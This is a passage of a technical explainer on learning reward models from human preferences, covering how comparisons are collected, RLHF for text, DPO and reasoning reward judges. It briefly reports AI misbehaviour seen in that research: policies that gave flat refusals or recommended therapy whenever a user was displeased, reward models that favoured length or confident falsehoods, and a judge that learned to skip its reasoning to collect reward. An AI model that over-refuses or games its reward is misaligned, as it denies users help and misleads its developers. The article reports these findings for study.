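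- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then answered a question that named it. Some of them then judged clips from a different task, set in space.
- **Question wording.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

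The table shows the share of choices that agreed with each model, in the control group and after the change.

| Change | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed information | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
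| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return, as in the 2022 study. That left less room to increase agreement with regret, and rewording the question did not increase it significantly. Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the new task either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason, because these participants found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return.

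In a version of the task where tunnels moved the van to a random place, neither of two reworded questions significantly increased agreement with the preference model it was designed for. The researchers designed one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", for a third model, but it shifted choices towards the regret model.

Displaying the numbers is only a demonstration, because an experimenter who could calculate them would already know the reward. The training and wording experiments are closer to practice, but they were small, and the researchers discarded 19 of 49 participants in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the main wording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention.

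Most of the changes led to better policies when the researchers fitted the matching model. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original task. The trained group's choices agreed with the model far more often than the control group's, but the rewards learned from those choices produced good driving less often. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what partial return can reveal about the reward, so a dataset can fit its model well and still be uninformative.

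### Better measurement, or different preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values. This is plausible in the van experiments, because everyone had learned the same dollar values and the researchers could check the inferred reward against them. Better driving by that standard therefore showed that the researchers were measuring those values more accurately.

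However, participants didn't always agree with the answers they gave. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, while those who learned to choose by regret rated theirs at 6.3. Some must have marked a path as better when they thought it was worse. An algorithm designed for partial return can use such answers correctly, but anyone who later treats them as a record of which path people wanted will be misled.

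Clarifying the question is harder to separate from supplying the answer when nobody knows the true reward. Asking people to consider only what happens within a clip clarifies the question, but telling them to favour the robot that moves further to the right, as Christiano's contractors were told for Hopper, supplies part of the answer. Practice with feedback can do both, because whoever writes the feedback has to decide which answers are correct. When people compare letters or pieces of advice, that decision depends on the feedback writer's own values.

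One check would be to train separate groups to choose in different ways, fit each group's answers with the matching model, and see whether the inferred rewards agree. If they don't, the training may have changed more than how people express their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several kinds of answer because they complement each other. In a lottery, for example, people's judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and their judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

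When people are asked only "Which path do you prefer?", each person can pick their own criterion, but the algorithm still has to assume one, which may not match theirs.

### Choosing questions people can answer

Researchers can also improve the questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that constructs its own pairs of driving manoeuvres. It keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it is. Every answer lowers the weight of the candidates under which that answer was unlikely, and the system designs the pair with the largest expected reduction in total weight, a method known as *volume removal*. In simulated driving, it found the intended reward faster than methods that didn't choose or didn't construct their questions. Sadigh and colleagues then tested it with real people.

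Volume removal can favour useless questions when combined with the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, two equally plausible reward functions might disagree about one question, with one giving clip A a 90% chance of winning and the other giving it 10%. Another question might show two nearly identical clips, so both functions predict 50%. Either answer to either question removes half the total weight, so volume removal scores the questions equally. But the second question can't distinguish the functions, and a person would struggle to answer it.

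Expected *information gain* avoids this problem:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Here *p* is the chance that A wins according to one candidate, a bar denotes the average over all candidates, and *H* measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when both answers are equally likely. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the first question and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. A good question is one whose answer the algorithm can't predict but the person could give confidently.

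*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared the two rules with real users. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every environment, and the difference was statistically significant. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the same comparison, including tests with a physical Fetch robot, and reports that information gain also made learning significantly faster in all cases. Participants ranked the relevant features of the behaviour before answering, which encouraged them to be consistent. People who hadn't thought about their priorities might answer less consistently.

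The formula also assumes that the algorithm can correctly predict when a person will be unsure. If people overlook a difference that the algorithm predicts they will notice, as in Xing's model of limited attention, it may keep choosing questions that they can't answer reliably. A design in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this by telling participants which feature the questions are about, such as a laptop near a robot carrying coffee. This might help people notice the laptop, but it might also suggest that the laptop should matter.

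### Learning which features matter

Even a well-chosen question helps little if the reward model describes behaviour in terms that people don't care about. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) learned the terms people do care about by watching them browse. The researchers asked 25 participants to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. Participants could search thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, and try out any that looked promising.

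The CLEA method learns features from which options a participant chooses to try. From one set of options on the screen, it takes two that the participant tried and one that they ignored, or two that they ignored and one that they tried. It then adjusts the features so that the matching two are closer together than either is to the third. Each participant chose to try an option about 73 times, taking roughly nine seconds each time. They also answered some ordinary questions, which took 27 seconds each.

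The researchers then had 42 new people rank signals, five at a time, and fitted simple reward models to the rankings. They tested five feature sizes for each of the three types of signal. In 13 of these 15 tests, features that used CLEA brought the reward model closest to the person's favourite signal. Both groups were real people, so the result shows that one group's browsing can help model another's tastes. But CLEA alone was best in only one test. In the other 12, the best features combined CLEA with standard methods that learn to reconstruct the signals. When larger reward models predicted rankings of head movements, features from an untrained random network did as well as CLEA's.

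### Asking how much, and why

A plain comparison doesn't show how strongly someone prefers the winner. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, recover some of this from indirect signs of strength, such as a quick answer. One person's quick answer may be another's slow one, so their method only compares answers within a group, such as those from the same person. It sorts a group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and looks for scores that make this order likely. If the winner's lead over the loser is *s*₁ in the stronger comparison and *s*₂ in the weaker one, the probability it maximises is

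$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The new formula gives a probability of 49% when the stronger preference has a lead of 2 and the weaker one a lead of 1, and 22% when the leads are swapped, so fitting favours a larger lead for the stronger preference. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probability either way. The new formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when a group has only one comparison.

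In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry. Real response times didn't improve the reward model when they were taken from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers that records how long each judgement took. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. Asking them whether a preference was slight or clear raised a benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement between annotators was more useful. In four simulated control tasks, the strength of each preference was taken from the true reward, and even then the improvements were often within the margin of error.

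People can also say why they chose a clip. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, each tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their network learns to predict both the choice and the tags. Some versions also penalize rewards that are large or change abruptly between steps. The researchers added the learned reward to an ordinary task reward and trained policies on the sum. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced each one.

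The results below are for the larger of two weights on the learned reward.

| Reward model learned from | Reached the goal safely | Annotators preferred its path |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal when there was no penalty. The penalty helped more and requires no extra work from people. Adding reasons to the penalty did not improve either score, except at the smaller weight, where the success rate rose from 75.0% to 78.3% but the annotators' ratings stayed about the same. With so few comparisons, the plain reward model probably fitted noise, and the reasons and the penalty may each have helped mainly by reducing this.

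## Reward models fitted to human judgements of text

Text can take longer to judge than the clips of vans and robots in these studies, which lasted seconds. A judge may have to read a long post and two summaries of it, check each summary for mistakes, and decide whether clarity matters more than completeness. Researchers who applied the method to text changed what they scored, what they built the reward model from, and how they trained the policy.

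### One response, one score

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The whole response is treated as one action with one score because a single word is rarely good or bad by itself, though people could in principle judge every token.

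The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, whose last layer turns a list of internal numbers, the *hidden representation*, into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that computes a weighted sum of the same numbers, which serves as the score. The copy can already distinguish topics and tones, so it mainly has to learn from the comparisons which differences matter to people.

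The standard procedure, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a pretrained language model to imitate them. The result is the starting policy.
2. The starting policy writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and annotators choose the best or rank them all.
3. The developer fits the reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.
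4. The policy answers further prompts, which need no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, the policy's reward is the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average penalty over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence. Suppose training has doubled the probability of every token in a 40-token summary. The logarithm is then 40 × 0.69, or about 28, and with β at 0.05 the summary loses 1.4 points. The penalty holds the policy near text that the comparisons cover and keeps it from always writing the same thing.

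### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt that used 60,000 human labels for summarisation. The researchers had asked annotators only to make sure the summaries were accurate. Annotators preferred sentences copied whole from the original, so the model learned to copy. This matched the annotators' choices well but wasn't what the researchers wanted.

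Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked much more closely with their annotators. The researchers trained them on shared examples, explained their own choices and answered questions in a chat room. Before seeing the original Reddit post, each annotator wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The annotators then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

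People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on human comparisons, to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from written summaries, the figure was 43%. The summaries from the models trained on comparisons were preferred partly because they were longer, but people still preferred those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether putting the same effort into collecting better example summaries would have worked as well.

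"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested its reward models on summaries that annotators had improved with small edits. The larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. The reward model had evidently learned to favor longer summaries more than people do.

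### Instructions and conversations

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained models called InstructGPT by applying the method to requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3, such as writing stories and answering questions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning on another 31,000.

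Each ranking covered four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in several pairs. They prevented this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's output 85% of the time. The figure was about 73% against a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. However, customers had written the prompts, and the annotators had to guess what each customer wanted.

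In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. For another 44,000, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, which the researchers treated as the less preferred one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality, but one trained on both sets of data could learn both.

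Asking people to choose the more harmful response steered conversations towards worse behaviour with each choice, so the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A flat refusal was enough to score well, and some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues also refreshed their data roughly weekly for about five weeks, using the latest policies to generate responses. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One dataset came entirely from the initial model. The other was an even mixture of that data, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had scored highest among several, and comparisons of responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. As in the *Pong* experiment, it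 helped to include behaviour produced during training in the reward model's data.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

These reward models predicted human choices correctly about two thirds to three quarters of the time, and people agreed with each other at similar rates.

| Study | Agreement between people | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 67% on news summaries | 66.5% on news summaries |
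| Ouyang and colleagues | 73% between annotators | 72% for annotators in the training data, 70% for others |
| Bai and colleagues | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | 74%, 70% and 67% on successively better responses |

To see how disagreement limits accuracy, suppose that a share *m* of annotators prefer the more popular response in a pair. The best a reward model can do is to pick the popular response, and it will then match a randomly chosen annotator with probability *m*. Two annotators agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other, which has a probability of

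$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If *m* is 84% for every pair, annotators agree 73% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 84%. But suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest. Annotators again agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), and now the best possible accuracy is also 73%. In general, if *a* is the rate of agreement,

$$a \;\leq\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

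Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, at 72%, may therefore have been close to its ceiling or more than ten points below it. Several judgements of each pair would show which, but researchers usually pay for just one so that they can cover more pairs. In the part of Stiennon and colleagues' data that had enough repeated judgements, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time.

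Some disagreement comes from carelessness or different readings of the task, and some from differences in taste. In Stiennon's study, two researchers agreed on 65 to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion can correct an oversight, though it can also lead one person to defer to the other.

Lower accuracy doesn't always mean a worse reward model. The accuracy of Bai and colleagues' models fell from 74% to 67% as the responses improved, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. *Calibration* is a fairer test. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each response, so that people choose a response 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated on data like their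 training data, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

Neither test detects a mistake that the annotators share. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. On a separate set of examples with answers chosen by researchers, the reward model gave a much higher score to a confident but inaccurate account of US presidential elections than to an honest "I don't know". A test set labelled by the same crowdworkers would probably count the same error as correct.

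### Training the policy directly

The standard procedure needs a second large model and a reinforcement learning run that can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to avoid both. Its method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the trained policy then defines a reward function.

The derivation starts from the same penalised goal. For a given prompt, the best policy maximises

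$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the sum of the top of the fraction over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra turns the goal into

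$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

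$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. It is an instance of the constant that comparisons leave free, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\beta \ln \dfrac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} + \beta \ln \dfrac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right)}$$

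DPO replaces π\* with the policy being trained and minimises the usual loss. The quantity β ln(π/π₀) acts as the score, and researchers call it the *implicit reward*.

Suppose the model has only two possible replies to the student with the late assignment, one polite and one curt. The polite reply's true reward is 3, the curt reply's is 2, and β is 0.5.

| | Polite reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
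| Starting probability | 10% | 90% |
| Starting probability × e^(reward / 0.5) | 40.3 | 49.1 |
| Best policy (each divided by the total, 89.5) | 45% | 55% |
| Implicit reward, 0.5 × ln(best / starting) | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Both implicit rewards are 0.5 × ln 89.5 ≈ 2.25 below the true ones, so the gap between them is still 1 and the predicted chance of choosing the polite reply is still 73%. DPO works in the other direction, from the annotators' choices to the policy. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance is 50%. If 73% of annotators choose the polite reply, training raises its probability to 45%, where the gap reaches 1. The best policy still gives the curt reply more often, because the implicit reward measures how far a reply's probability has moved from its starting value.

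Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. In another experiment, the true reward was a classifier's rating of how positive a film review was. DPO earned more of this reward than PPO at the same distance from the starting policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since that version of PPO used no reward model, its disadvantage came at least partly from the reinforcement learning.

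### Where the two kinds of reward model part

DPO and a separate reward model use the same comparisons, choice formula and loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, DPO's implicit reward can also represent any reward function, up to a free constant for each prompt. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach the best policy if the comparisons are unlimited and both networks are flexible enough.

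The standard procedure and DPO can perform differently when a network is too limited. If the policy network can't represent the best policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, the standard procedure does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the standard procedure. This might matter for a system such as InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

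DPO and a separate reward model can also differ when comparisons are scarce. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only *k* of *d* features. With *n* comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of *d*/*n*, while a separate reward model can reach about *k* ln(*d*)/*n*. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92. The separate model has this advantage because it is fitted with a method that looks for a reward with few relevant features, which an ordinary fit does not do explicitly.

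Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained separate and implicit reward models to score responses that agreed with a statement above responses that disagreed. Both kinds were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

The separate reward model scores a response's hidden representation, which tends to be similar for sentences with the same meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact tokens, so raising the probability of "I agree with that" can lower the probability, and therefore the score, of "That's my view too", even though the two mean the same thing.

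The difference is smaller in more realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. The separate reward models were usually more accurate on new comparisons of the same sort and on versions paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the implicit ones did as well or better. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average, and by at most 7%, across five kinds of unfamiliar data.

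An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them does not seem to explain its lower accuracy. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. The task is to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model, yet it never produced a correct route.

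For a developer who only wants a policy, these differences matter if they make the policy worse. They matter more when the developer uses the implicit reward to label new comparisons for further training, because its errors then enter the training data. Lin and colleagues recommend a separate reward model for that purpose.

### Forty million comparisons

The early studies used tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models, and kept 26 million after checking. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

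The first stage of checking covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people carefully labelled some pairs, which the researchers used to find the current reward model's mistakes. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it had got wrong. Several language models labelled these pairs, with examples of human judgements in the prompt, and the researchers trained the next reward model on the labels. After the last round, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of pairs without further human involvement, partly by comparing the labels with the judgements of a reward model trained only on the human labels.

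Checking the data mattered more than adding to it. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the reward model. In a test of a single round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human judgements made the score 0.9 points higher than with their unaided labels.

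The result also depended on what the human annotators had to work with:

| Information available to annotators | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| (No new pairs) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also an AI-written guide to what matters in this comparison | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, tools for running code and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labels could be chance, but the gain from the full set of tools is too large for that. The larger gain fits Xing's argument that when judges miss what matters, more labels of the same kind don't help much, but helping the judges notice it does. However, the guide and the assistants may also have drawn annotators towards a language model's opinions, and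 a benchmark score can't separate the two effects.

The checking rejected about 14 million pairs. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on rejected pairs and added them to the training data, the average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the public labels had been the wrong way round.

### People, AI judges and automatic checks

Researchers used AI judgements in the method before these large datasets appeared. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model's judgements for harmlessness. People wrote principles for the model to apply instead of making thousands of choices themselves. This is much cheaper, and the model can apply the principles to any number of responses.

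Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges of summaries. In one set of comparisons between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time and people chose it 58% of the time, so they disagreed about which method had won. GPT-4 tended to favour longer, more repetitive summaries, and a consistent bias like this can change the overall result even when agreement on individual pairs is high. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time, although its agreement with people on individual pairs fell slightly, to 67%.

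Developers don't need to infer a preference when a program can check the response. The program can test whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes a set of tests, and reward the policy if it does. Liu and colleagues point out that such rules can't capture most of what people want from a response, which leaves a role for reward models fitted to comparisons. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still presented demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning as the standard sequence, while noting that developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and to train agents.

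Post-training in 2026 can use all of these sources, even for a single request. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts bookings by date, with an explanation. Tests can check the program, a reward model fitted to human comparisons can score the explanation, and an AI judge, such as a generative reward model, can check whether the response follows a written rule about customers' personal data.

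A developer who adds up separate rewards for parts of a response, such as a program and its explanation, has to choose how much weight to give each one. An annotator who compares two whole responses makes this decision when choosing between them, for instance by accepting a clumsy explanation because the program works. The developer's weights are hard to interpret because the rewards can be on different scales. A test might give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, while a gap of 1 between two Bradley–Terry scores means that about 73% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring explanation.

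## Reward models trained by reinforcement learning

A *scalar reward model*, which returns one number for each response, has to detect everything relevant in a single pass over the text. It can't check a dose against the original document before scoring, and readers can't tell from the score whether the dose affected it. A generative reward model writes before it judges, so it can compare the doses, solve a mathematics problem itself or list what a good answer needs. Any capable language model can do this when prompted. In 2025, several groups began training models to do it by reinforcement learning.

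### The judge becomes the policy

In the standard procedure, the policy writes and the reward model scores what it wrote. Here the judge is itself a policy. Its observation is a prompt with two responses, its action is the written assessment with the verdict at the end, and its reward depends on whether the verdict matches the recorded choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, write the goal in the same form that developers use for a chatbot:

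$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *x* is the prompt with its two responses, *j* is the assessment, and *R* is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The second term keeps the judge near the language model it started from.

Supervised learning can't directly teach a reward model to write assessments, because a preference dataset records which response people chose but seldom contains a good assessment to imitate. Reinforcement learning requires only the recorded choices. The model writes different assessments, and training makes the ones that end in verdicts matching those choices more likely.

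### One update with eight assessments

The usual algorithm is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the average of several attempts at the same question. One update works like this:

1. The model writes several assessments of one pair. They differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
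2. A program reads each verdict and gives it 1 if it matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward. The result is the assessment's advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in assessments with a positive advantage, and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose people preferred the summary with the right dose to one with the wrong dose, and the model writes eight assessments of the pair.

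| Assessments | Content | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Check both doses against the original | Right | 1 | +0.375 |
| 2 | Praise the tone of the correct summary | Right | 1 | +0.375 |
| 3 | Praise the layout of the other summary | Wrong | 0 | −0.625 |

The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, here 0.48, which gives advantages of +0.77 for each right verdict and −1.29 for each wrong one. After that division, rewards of 1 and −1 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. If all eight verdicts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

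The two assessments that praised the tone receive the same reward as the three that checked the dose. The verdict has only two possible values, so a worthless assessment still receives the reward about half the time.

A Bradley–Terry fit learns what share of people prefer each reply, but a judge rewarded for matching people's choices does best by always naming the more popular reply, even if only 73% of people prefer it. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, training therefore pushes the judge towards certainty, and its choices don't reflect how large the majority is.

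*Think Twice* (2025) tried to capture the strength of each preference with labels from −3 to 3. This worked worse than a plain right-or-wrong reward because the model learned to match the exact value instead of identifying the better response. The experiments also needed a check on the output's format, because without it the model learned to skip its reasoning and print only the answer.

### Four designs from 2025

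*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model writes principles suited to the request, criticises each response against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. RM-R1 first classifies the request by type. For a conversation, it writes a list of weighted criteria, and for mathematics or code it solves the problem itself before looking at the responses. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) leave the form of the assessment more open.

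| System | Pairs for reinforcement learning | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 237,000 | The preferred response gets the highest score, with no tie |
| RM-R1 | Under 100,000, from public preference, mathematics and code data | The verdict matches the label |
| J1 | 22,000, all synthetic | The verdict matches the label, in one version for both orders of the responses |
| Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs) | About 420,000, many labelled by GPT-4o or by automatic checks | The verdict matches the label |

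The synthetic pairs for J1 contain no human preferences. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and this answer was used as the worse response. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer.

A language model that compares two responses often changes its verdict when their order is reversed. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model behind J1 changed its verdict on 44% of pairs in one test of correctness. Training on both orders reduced this to 37%, and giving the reward only when the verdict was right in both orders reduced it to 29%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one response at a time from 0 to 10. It receives the reward if the preferred response gets the higher score, so it can still learn from comparisons. Order can't affect this version, and it gave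 equal scores to only 9% of pairs. It was right on 54% of pairs, while the best two-response version was right in both orders on 44%. DeepSeek-GRM's developers shuffle the responses before each assessment, and the prompt for RRMs includes an instruction to ignore their order.

All four systems can use extra computation at judgement time. A generative model can write several assessments of a response and take a vote, whereas a scalar model returns the same score each time. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across its benchmarks with one assessment and 71.0 with 32. The average rose to 72.8 when a second reward model, built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model and trained to identify sound assessments, was used to discard the worse half. For J1, 32 assessments added at most 1.5 points. Longer assessments helped RM-R1 and RRMs. However, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger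 model trained for long reasoning, performed worse on a sample of 300 pairs than a smaller model they had fine-tuned for judging.

### The same data without the reasoning

These systems often beat older scalar models on public benchmarks, but they started from different language models and learned from different data. The DeepSeek group made a closer comparison by training a scalar Bradley–Terry model from Gemma-2-27B, the same language model its own system started from, on all the data a scalar model could use.

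| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general) | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB (general) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Answers with a checkable solution | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Votes by chatbot users | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

The generative model had the better average, but the scalar model predicted real users' votes more accurately, even when the generative model produced 32 assessments for each judgement.

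*Reward Reasoning Model* includes a baseline that was trained on the same pairs but gave its verdict without writing anything first. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version scored 91.2 on RewardBench and the baseline 90.4. Nearly all of the gain came from mathematics and code, where the reasoning version was 98.3% accurate and the baseline 90.9%. On difficult conversations, the reasoning version was less accurate, at 81.1% compared with 85.1%. On a separate test labelled by people, it agreed with the labels 78.8% of the time and the baseline 76.7%.

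RM-R1 shows a larger benefit. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for the same starting model trained on the full data to give only the answer. However, RM-R1 had also been trained to imitate about 8,700 assessments written by stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude. Imitation alone reached 79.2, so reinforcement learning added 2 points.

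### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

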